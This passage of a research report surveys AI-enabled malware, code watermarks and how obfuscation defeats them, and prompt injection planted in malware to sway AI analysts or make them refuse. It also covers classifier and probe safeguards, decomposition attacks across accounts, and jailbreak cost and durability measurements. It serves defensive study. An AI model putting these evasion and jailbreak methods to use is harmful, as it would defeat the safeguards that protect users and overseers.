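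Google listed five malware families with new uses of AI, and had seen three of them in real operations. PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian state-backed group used against Ukraine, was the first malware Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. It used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to generate commands for collecting documents and information about the computer, but it did not rewrite itself.

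Malware that depends on a hosted model gives the model's provider a chance to intervene. Google disabled the accounts and other resources linked to PROMPTFLUX, and used what it learned to strengthen Gemini and its classifiers. An attacker who runs an open-weight model avoids this risk, but needs somewhere to run it.

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described another malware family, HONESTCUE, which used Gemini to generate the code for its next stage. That code downloaded and ran a further malicious program. Google thought one person or a small group was probably still testing the idea, and reported no revolutionary change in the threat. It also considered the request to Gemini unlikely to look malicious out of context, so a guardrail that judged only the request would probably have allowed it.

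By August 2026, such malware was still rare on real computers. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) examined 405 samples for the security company Palo Alto Networks. The samples included programs that a model had written, programs that called a model, and programs that merely used an AI brand as a disguise. Only 12 had appeared on computers running the company's endpoint protection, and about 97% existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal.

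McBroom reports that the company's products blocked every sample that would otherwise have reached a customer, because AI changes how people write the code but not how it runs. This fits the reasoning behind behavioural detection, but the company was assessing its own products. It also could not count AI-written malware that nobody had recognised as such, which may be the most successful kind.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly deploying frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. This development is different from malware that rewrites itself, and may be more important.

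### Marking code instead of recognising it

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a provider builds into a model's output. It could help investigators trace malware to an account, but it can't prevent the model from writing the malware. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed one for this purpose in *MCGMark*.

A language model writes code one token at a time and usually has several plausible choices for the next one. MCGMark uses a secret key to split the model's vocabulary into two groups. A token from one group records a 0, and a token from the other records a 1. A sequence of 24 bits identifies the user, and the model repeats it as often as the length of the code allows. MCGMark keeps the mark out of comments and variable names, which are easy to change, and steers the model towards tokens that were already likely.

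The design appears to reserve half of its 24 bits for correcting errors. That would leave enough to distinguish only 4,096 users, compared with nearly 17 million if all 24 were available. A large provider would need a longer mark, which requires more code to hold it.

Ning and colleagues tested MCGMark on three open models with 406 prompts for malicious code, limiting each answer to 400 tokens. MCGMark embedded its mark in about 85% of answers on average. With DeepSeek-Coder, the model that worked best, the detector read 353 of 361 marks correctly. Ten developers who compared marked and unmarked code did no better than chance at telling them apart.

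To test whether the mark survives editing, the researchers edited 50 marked programs in eight ways, such as renaming variables, deleting comments and adding useless statements. The mark survived 1,147 of the 1,200 edits. It survived least often when they changed or removed assignment statements, lasting through 129 of 150 edits according to the results table, or 119 according to the text.

Ning and colleagues intended these edits to be ones that someone with little programming skill could make. An attacker with a second language model would probably rewrite the whole program, which none of these edits did. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) tested stronger changes using obfuscation, which makes code hard to read without changing what it does. Obfuscation reduced detection almost to the level of random guessing for a widely used class of code watermarks, which choose each split of the vocabulary from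 the preceding tokens.

*Disappearing Ink* also gives a mathematical argument for this result. Under an assumption that its experiments support, enough obfuscation makes marked code look the same to the detector as unmarked code:

share of marked programs missed → 1 − false-alarm rate

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked programs would then miss 99% of marked ones. MCGMark also bases its splits on earlier tokens, so it probably has the same weakness, though skipping easily changed text might help a little.

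MCGMark also made the models 7 to 10 times slower. It has to put an identifier in all the code a model writes, including code for honest programmers, because harmless code can become part of malware. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. The method seems most useful against careless attackers who use a hosted model and barely edit its output.

### Text aimed at AI malware analysts

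Security teams increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files. A model can explain in plain English what a program does, and may recognise its purpose even when the code takes an unfamiliar form. But the model receives the attacker's file together with the analyst's question, and may wrongly treat text in the file as an instruction.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples from four families that contained text aimed at language models. The threat intelligence group Cisco Talos had collected the samples between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest, FRUITSHELL, had a comment saying that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers, but it contained no code for generating them. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four attackers.

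In Talos's tests, the most effective techniques swayed the model's analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This shows that the weakness is real, though a typical attempt probably succeeds less often.

Some attackers try to make the model refuse to analyze the file instead of persuading it that the file is safe. *GuardBreaker*, by the security company ESET, describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to install other malware, but it also contained a comment asking for help making a nuclear weapon. ESET believes the attackers wanted an AI scanner to refuse that request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

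ESET calls this an attempt and reports no case in which it worked. It also lists similar attempts in software packages that attackers published for other programmers to install. Some packages contained fake instructions to the model or text on forbidden topics. Another package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently so that the model would reach its limit on input text before it got to the harmful part.

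If such a comment did work, the guardrail would harm the people it should protect, because the model would respond to a sensitive phrase regardless of its source.

The attackers' text has to be readable to affect the model, so ordinary scanners can search for it. Fetterman recommends building analysis systems that always treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. In *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), ESET's Juraj Janosik argues that AI analysis needs support from other methods, including sandboxes and behavioural analysis. A security team could also treat a refusal as a warning sign and send the file to a sandbox, where a comment doesn't affect what the program does.

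## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Saebo and colleagues tested closed models in 2026 and found that nearly all the refusals they recorded came from filters around the models. Such filters are usually classifiers. How much they stop depends mainly on what they can read and how many harmless requests the provider is willing to block.

### How a classifier reaches a decision

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented design. Anthropic built them to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their test results are only indirect evidence of how well classifiers block malicious code. The method works for any topic that someone can describe in written rules.

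Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to allow and what to block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without refusal training then wrote examples of both allowed and blocked requests and answers. The researchers had these translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks to train the classifier on the same content in many forms. They added harmless text from contractors and fine-tuned a language model on the labelled collection. To cover a new danger, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

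The finished classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the text is harmful. The provider chooses a threshold and blocks anything that scores above it. If a request to test a login page for weak passwords scores 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 lets it through and a threshold of 0.3 blocks it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, which are called false positives. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives, including a limit of 5% for ordinary single-message requests.

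Classifiers also differ in what they read.

| Type | What it reads | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The request | Can block before the model writes anything | Doesn't know what the answer will contain |
| Output | The answer as the model writes it | Can catch harmful content however innocent the request looked | Can miss an answer that makes sense only alongside the request |
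| Exchange | The request and the answer together | Can recognise a disguised answer | Costs more to run |
| Activation (a "probe") | Numbers the model computes internally as it reads and writes | Adds very little computation | Works only for whoever runs the model |

An output classifier has to work before the answer is complete, because the user sees the text as the model writes it. Sharma and colleagues' classifier updates a score after every token to predict whether the full answer will be harmful. The system stops the model as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

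### The safety margin and the base rate

A provider can deliberately set the threshold low enough to block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin covers much of the low-risk dual-use class and some benign work. It also protects against minor jailbreaks, since an attacker who gets only slightly past the threshold gets answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway. The drawback is that honest programmers have harmless requests blocked. This problem grew after Anthropic retrained a classifier in June 2026, because the new version flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

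A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In testing, the system passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research questions but gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change let more harmful requests through.

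Even an accurate classifier will be wrong most of the times it blocks something if malicious requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. The classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It then blocks 990 malicious requests and 9,990 harmless ones:

share of blocks that are correct = 990 ÷ (990 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

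About ten of every eleven blocked requests come from honest users, so only about 9% of blocks are correct. Catching every malicious request would barely change that share, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to 66% and leave only about 500 mistaken blocks. If only 100 of the million requests were malicious, about 1% of the original classifier's blocks would be correct.

A classifier whose blocks are often wrong may be tolerable if a block only sends the request to another model, but it would be a poor basis for suspending accounts. Pramod and colleagues argue that the key measure of a monitor is its catch rate at a chosen false-positive rate, because a company can accept blocking only a small fraction of harmless traffic.

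### What the first version withstood

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 to break it. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Participants had to find one technique that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. No reported technique got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

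The prototype was far too strict for normal use, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It also had a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced the success to this bug.

The next version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which was not statistically significant.

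Another experiment compared the layers, using a sample of prompts from the prototype's bounty programme. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and then adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The participants had written these prompts to get past a guarded system, so the figures don't show how often refusal training stops a plain request.

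In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model online for a week. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours, trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, and then four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline. The often-quoted figure of one fully successful attack in 3,700 hours comes from this demonstration and depends on how Anthropic classified the other three.

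The demonstration was in some ways easier for attackers than real use would be. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, but a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated people who kept triggering them.

### The January 2026 revision

In the first version, neither classifier saw the request and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could exploit this by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model disguise its answer. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

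The team therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which increased the compute needed to run the safeguards by 50%. To reduce that, they added a first classifier that uses less compute. It screens all traffic and escalates about 10% to the exchange classifier for a decision. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because escalating a request does not block it.

In the final system, a linear probe does the first screening. It multiplies each of the model's internal activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

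Training a probe to score unfinished answers raises a problem, because the label describes the whole exchange. Suppose two answers share the same harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 0.5, since half of the examples containing it have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a different weight in training:

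weight of a token = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens in the exchange

The score is the raw value before conversion to a probability, averaged over the last 16 tokens. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can keep its score low during the opening and raise it when the harmful part begins. In a harmless exchange, any token with a high score gets a large weight, which trains the probe to avoid confident false alarms.

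When the probe escalates an exchange, the final decision combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the separate classifier's score, weighted 0.45. The two work well together because their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

The next table compares the four systems. A serious flaw is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

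| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious flaws found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly reduces the computation needed for screening. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% overhead on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The gain in robustness is less certain. Testers found one flaw in 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Had the final system been no better than the first, they would have expected to find three or four flaws, a difference that could easily be luck. The bounty for the two-stage version also produced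 no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. That figure comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025, which came from a small sample and a classifier for chemical weapons only. In the newer paper's comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate systems refused fewer harmless queries than the final one.

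### Reading activations for cyber misuse

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on the kind of work coding agents do. They built it for Beam, a language model from their employer, Reflection AI. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters. Unlike Anthropic's linear probe, it has a learned running memory of the session, so much earlier messages can affect its score.

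For training, the researchers split agent sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model labelled more than a million chunks as harmful or harmless, and the researchers excluded any it couldn't classify from the scoring. Labelling chunks separately lets the probe learn that when a harmful request is followed by a refusal, only the request is harmful. Probes trained with one label per session were worse at finding where the harm occurred.

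The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that the researchers prompted to act as a monitor. They set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught in agent sessions | 93.1 | 72.7 |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Harmful stand-alone requests caught | 78.7 | 75.5 |
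| Harmless stand-alone requests flagged | 5.73 | 2.93 |

The probe did much better in long agent sessions, but all three language models that Alfano and colleagues tried beat it on stand-alone requests when the monitors were compared at equally low false-positive rates. Some of the probe's advantage in agent sessions probably comes from training on labels made in the same way as the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow.

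They also replayed successful attacks that an automated tester had recorded against Beam. The probe cut the estimated share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%, but it still missed at least one successful attack in 16 of the 88 kinds of misuse. The tester had made the attacks without feedback from the probe, so they were not adapted to evade it.

Monitoring reduced the model's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but this required a fifth graphics processor alongside the four that ran the model. When the probe shared one of those four, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

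### Stacking classifiers around an open model

Outside researchers can rarely study a commercial provider's safeguards in detail, so McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built an open version in *STACK*. They put an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, and compared several models as classifiers. They required each classifier to be smaller than the model it guarded. They set every pipeline to refuse 15% of a collection of harmless requests, which is too strict for most products and gave the defence an advantage.

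The best classifier was Gemma 2, a general model that McKenzie and colleagues had shown a few examples. It outperformed ShieldGemma, a safety model that Google had fine-tuned from the same base model. They tried three published jailbreak methods, repeating each many times per request. With Gemma 2 as the classifier, none of the methods succeeded on a set of requests for clearly dangerous help. The pipeline did worse on a broader set of harmful requests, possibly because many were dual use and easier to present as legitimate. A pipeline for cybersecurity would probably have the same problem, because much of the work in that field is dual use.

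An attack designed for this kind of pipeline nevertheless succeeded on 71% of the clearly dangerous requests.

Commercial classifiers have also failed against automated attacks. One such attack produced a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about $330 and 660,000 queries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026). In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) date the test to 27 November 2025, a few days before Anthropic began a trial run of its revised system, so the result probably applies to an earlier version.

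Davies and colleagues conclude that better screening of single exchanges is unlikely to be enough, and that providers also need to look for suspicious patterns across many queries. An attack that sends hundreds of thousands of queries is conspicuous in total, even if no single query looks suspicious. The institute ran its tests on accounts exempt from bans, and expects that an ordinary account would have been banned after repeated flags. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would need almost two years to send 660,000 queries, but an attacker with 660 accounts could send them in a day unless the provider noticed that the accounts were linked.

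### Monitoring across sessions and accounts

The simplest form of wider monitoring counts how often each account triggers a classifier. This can expose someone who keeps rewording a forbidden request, but it is much less useful against decomposition.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for tasks split across many accounts. It works in four steps:

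1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar requests from other accounts.
3. It adds up the highest suspicion scores in the cluster.
4. If the total is high enough, or the new request is suspicious by itself, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to allow the request.

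Comparing a request with cluster averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The language model in the last step also rarely runs, so about 99% of requests have almost no added delay.

The researchers tested the new monitor on hacking exercises that one program had divided among several agents and that were hidden in ordinary coding and web traffic. An ordinary monitor caught these divided attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of the divided attacks, while the ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, and each wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations.

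Real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of attacks, which would make screening harder. In the base-rate example, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would interrupt nearly 14,700 harmless users to stop some of the 1,000 malicious ones.

Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings then attacked it for two months. They found that superficial changes could scatter related requests across different clusters, so the researchers redesigned the monitor to check several nearby clusters at once. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people tend to reuse variants of the same attack when they change accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise each part can still evade it.

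Giving monitors more history doesn't solve the problem by itself. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over a series of code changes. Monitors that simply received more of the history missed it. The only monitor that caught it kept a running record of suspicious signs.

A cluster of related requests also doesn't show whether the people sending them are cooperating. Thirty students doing the same security exercise may look much like one attacker with thirty accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines this case by keeping the visible traffic the same and changing only whether the users pool their answers. A monitor has to treat identical traffic alike, so it will either let the attacker through or block the students. Verifying identities helps only if it reveals that several accounts belong to the same person or group.

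*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) points out that even monitoring a user's requests together is incomplete when someone spreads the work over several accounts, providers or periods of time. One company normally can't see another's traffic. Providers could share warnings about suspicious activity, but this would mean telling competitors something about their customers.

### Defences built from agents

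A classifier learns from a fixed set of examples and may miss jailbreaks that appear after its training. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) try to keep a defence current with agents that update their own reference material. One agent compares each request with a library of known jailbreaks and with summaries of published attack methods. A second agent compares the model's answer with examples of harmful answers. The system regularly searches for new datasets and papers to add. If the second agent catches something the first missed, the system also saves the request for future comparisons.

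In tests against more than ten kinds of jailbreak, this system detected about 94% of attacks, compared with about 72% for Llama Guard 4, a conventional safety classifier. Starting with an empty library and no outside material, the agent that checks requests went from detecting 3.3% of attacks to 80% after about 90 examples. It learned fastest from attacks built on fixed templates. Against two methods that keep refining the prompt, the complete system detected between 70% and 91% of attacks, depending on the method and the target.

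GuardrailAgent's false-positive rate was 1.6%, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. In the base-rate example, about 6% of GuardrailAgent's blocks would be correct, compared with 42% of Llama Guard's, even though GuardrailAgent would catch more of the attacks. The estimate is rough because the test included only 1,000 harmless prompts, so Llama Guard's rate represents a single mistake.

Speed is a bigger obstacle for coding agents. Checking a request took 6.8 seconds on average and checking an answer took another 3.6, and the two checks together cost just under one cent. Running both on each of 200 steps would add about 35 minutes to a coding agent's session. The researchers chose three older models with weak protection of their own, including GPT-3.5, so the tests don't show how much protection the system would add to a current model that already has strong classifiers.

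## Measuring how long a guardrail lasts

A classifier that catches 94% of this month's jailbreaks may catch fewer of next month's, and a skilled attacker may find a way past it in an afternoon. A guardrail's durability is how much time, money or effort it takes for the guardrail to fail, and how well it resists attacks after repair. There are at least five ways to measure durability.

| Measure | What it shows | What can mislead |
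|---|---|---|
| Success rate within a fixed number of attempts | How well the guardrail resists someone who soon gives up | Real attackers may try more often than the testers did |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | How much skilled work a break takes | Experts differ, and software may do much of the work |
| Money or queries to find one | How large a budget an attacker needs | The total may leave out the cost of building the tools |
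| Calendar time from release to a public break | How long the guardrail held in practice | It depends on how many people try and whether they publish |
| Time from report to repair | How long a known weakness stays open | A repair may stop only the reported version of the attack |

Calendar time and hours of attack can give different estimates of how long the same guardrail lasts. The guarded model that Anthropic opened to the public in February 2025 lasted only five days, but people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it that week. A system that nobody attacks could last for years and still take an expert only ten minutes to break.

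Finding a jailbreak also takes far more work than reusing it. If someone spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and then publishes it, the next person may need only a few minutes to use it. Expert hours and search effort measure how hard the first break is, while the time taken to repair the guardrail determines how many other people can use the jailbreak.

### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

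In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

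That figure probably overstates the general trend. The expert broke the older system with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes mainly shows that the company had not fixed a known weakness. The newer system required a new attack. The institute doesn't name the systems, and they may come from different companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the red team he leads at the institute, Xander Davies said that recent models took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break, depending on the provider. That tenfold gap between providers could explain part of the 40-fold gap between the two systems.

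Differences between harm areas are even larger. Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. According to the institute, such gaps exist because companies build some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, for a single type of misuse, and because subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to block. Cybersecurity has many legitimate uses, so a long jailbreak time for biological misuse is little evidence of how well the same product resists requests for malicious code.

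More capable models are not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a set of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model may even be easier to attack if it can decode text that a weaker monitoring model can't. The institute attributes most of the improvement in robustness to the effort companies put into their defences.

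By May 2026, the institute's experts needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Companies had defended the biological category best, and Davies's earlier example from outside it took only 10 minutes. Hacking is also outside that category, so the six-hour result suggests that at least one company had considerably strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards. This is only one result, though, and the newspaper doesn't say whether the experts defined success the same way in the earlier tests.

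Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". One problem is that attackers also improve. If a team with better tools still needs six hours, the guardrail is probably stronger than one that took six hours to break a year earlier. Attackers also automate some of their prompting. In a session that the newspaper watched, the team used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot after it refused a request about a biological weapon. An hour of expert time can therefore involve very different numbers of attempts.

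By its December report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Davies expects attacks to become more complex as defences improve.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures a guardrail's durability in money. In June and July 2026, the researchers, working with the California nonprofit research group FAR.AI, attacked four leading models in the same way.

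They wrote 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests whose content is harmful whatever the user's stated purpose, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. The other half are less technical but openly harmful.

To build the attacks, the researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester assembled another 500 using techniques that tend to work.

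Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests. If it again worked on at least half, they ran it on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak for an area if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

The table shows the totals. Each jailbreak counts once, however many areas it works in, and the costs are for random search.

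| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak areas that random search had found. An attacker who knows what tends to work would therefore pay much less than the table suggests.

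Timm and colleagues also tested three older models. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. They found none for Grok 4.5 in biology, where the expert-guided attacks had found ten for Grok 4.3. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A company can evidently fix one area without improving the others.

Automatic judges decided whether an answer was harmful, relevant and detailed enough. In a sample of 600 answers that people also labelled, the judges counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes, so the number of jailbreaks is more likely to be too low than too high. In biology, the judges missed a third of the successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and would not count as universal. The judges probably missed fewer successes from the strongest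 attacks, since ten of those attacks did pass for Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence that their guardrails held than it looks.

### The cyber results

The judges were more accurate on cyber requests, where they raised no false alarms on 92 failed attacks and missed 5 of 44 successful ones. The next table shows the cyber results. Before using any jailbreaks, the researchers sent each request ten times to see whether repetition alone would work. The dollar figures are estimates for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools.

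| Cyber measure | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests answered at least once in ten tries, out of 72 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Technical requests blocked before the model wrote anything | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Openly harmful requests blocked before the model wrote anything | 0% | 0% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Cost of a universal jailbreak, with quick screening | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
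| Cost of a universal jailbreak, without screening | $954 | $6,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 look equally safe when someone repeats a plain request ten times, since neither answered any of the 72 requests. But they differ clearly in how hard it is to develop a universal jailbreak against them.

Filters that act before the model answers probably explain some of that difference. The two models that withstood the attacks blocked most or all of the cyber requests this way, while the other two blocked none. But the filters can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol blocked fewer than 3% of plain chemical requests this way and the researchers found no universal jailbreak for it in that area either.

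*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the announcement of these results, gives a much lower cyber cost for Grok 4.5, at $24. That appears to be a simple average, the amount spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The $206 estimate includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and allows for near-duplicates. The method also affects how the areas rank, since cyber was Grok's weakest area by the simple average but, by the fuller estimate, the most expensive of the four areas in which the researchers found jailbreaks.

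### What zero successes in 1,000 trials shows

Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random attacks doesn't prove that none exists. Suppose that a share p of all the possible combinations would work, and that each attack is an independent random draw. Then:

chance of no success in 1,000 trials = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If p were 1%, the chance of zero successes would be about 0.004%. If p were 0.3%, it would be about 5%. A result of zero therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations work. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

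Even with an upper limit of 0.3%, as many as 300,000 combinations in a pool of 100 million could be working jailbreaks. The limit also applies only to combinations of these 67 techniques, not to those that include a technique the researchers left out.

The 500 expert-guided attacks don't belong in this formula because the tester chose them deliberately. Their failure against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is arguably the better evidence of strong guardrails, because most of them worked on Grok 4.5.

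To turn such results into a cost, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tests candidates one at a time:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before a success

The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, discards it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the remaining candidates on 103 requests. Testing on 103 requests can fairly reliably distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. The estimate goes up if the successful candidates resemble one another, because ten versions of one idea give the attacker fewer independent chances than ten different ideas.

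With no successes, the last term in the formula would be infinite. The researchers therefore replace zero with three, which is roughly the highest expected number of successes consistent with finding none, at 95% confidence. The attacker would then need to try about 333 candidates (1,000 ÷ 3) on average. The reported minimum of $14,200 is roughly $43 per candidate.

The $14,200 figure is a lower limit on the average cost to an attacker, although the researchers describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. A lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of the combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 candidates, for about $4,300.

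The minimum also depends on how many attacks the researchers tried. If they had tried 10,000 random attacks without success, the minimum would have been about ten times as high, even though the models were no stronger. They give the same $14,200 for every area in which they found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, so readers can't use the figure to tell which of those guardrails is strongest. The ranking of the four models is more reliable, since it stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions.

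The most important limitation is that Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, because searching against live models for so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. They wrote all the messages in advance, including the follow-ups. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says explicitly that this is not the hardest possible test.

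The $14,200 figure therefore can't be used to estimate what an adaptive attacker would pay. The adaptive, automated attack that broke an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330. FAR.AI also tested only chat, so its results don't show how the same models behave as coding agents.

### Developers' tests of recent models

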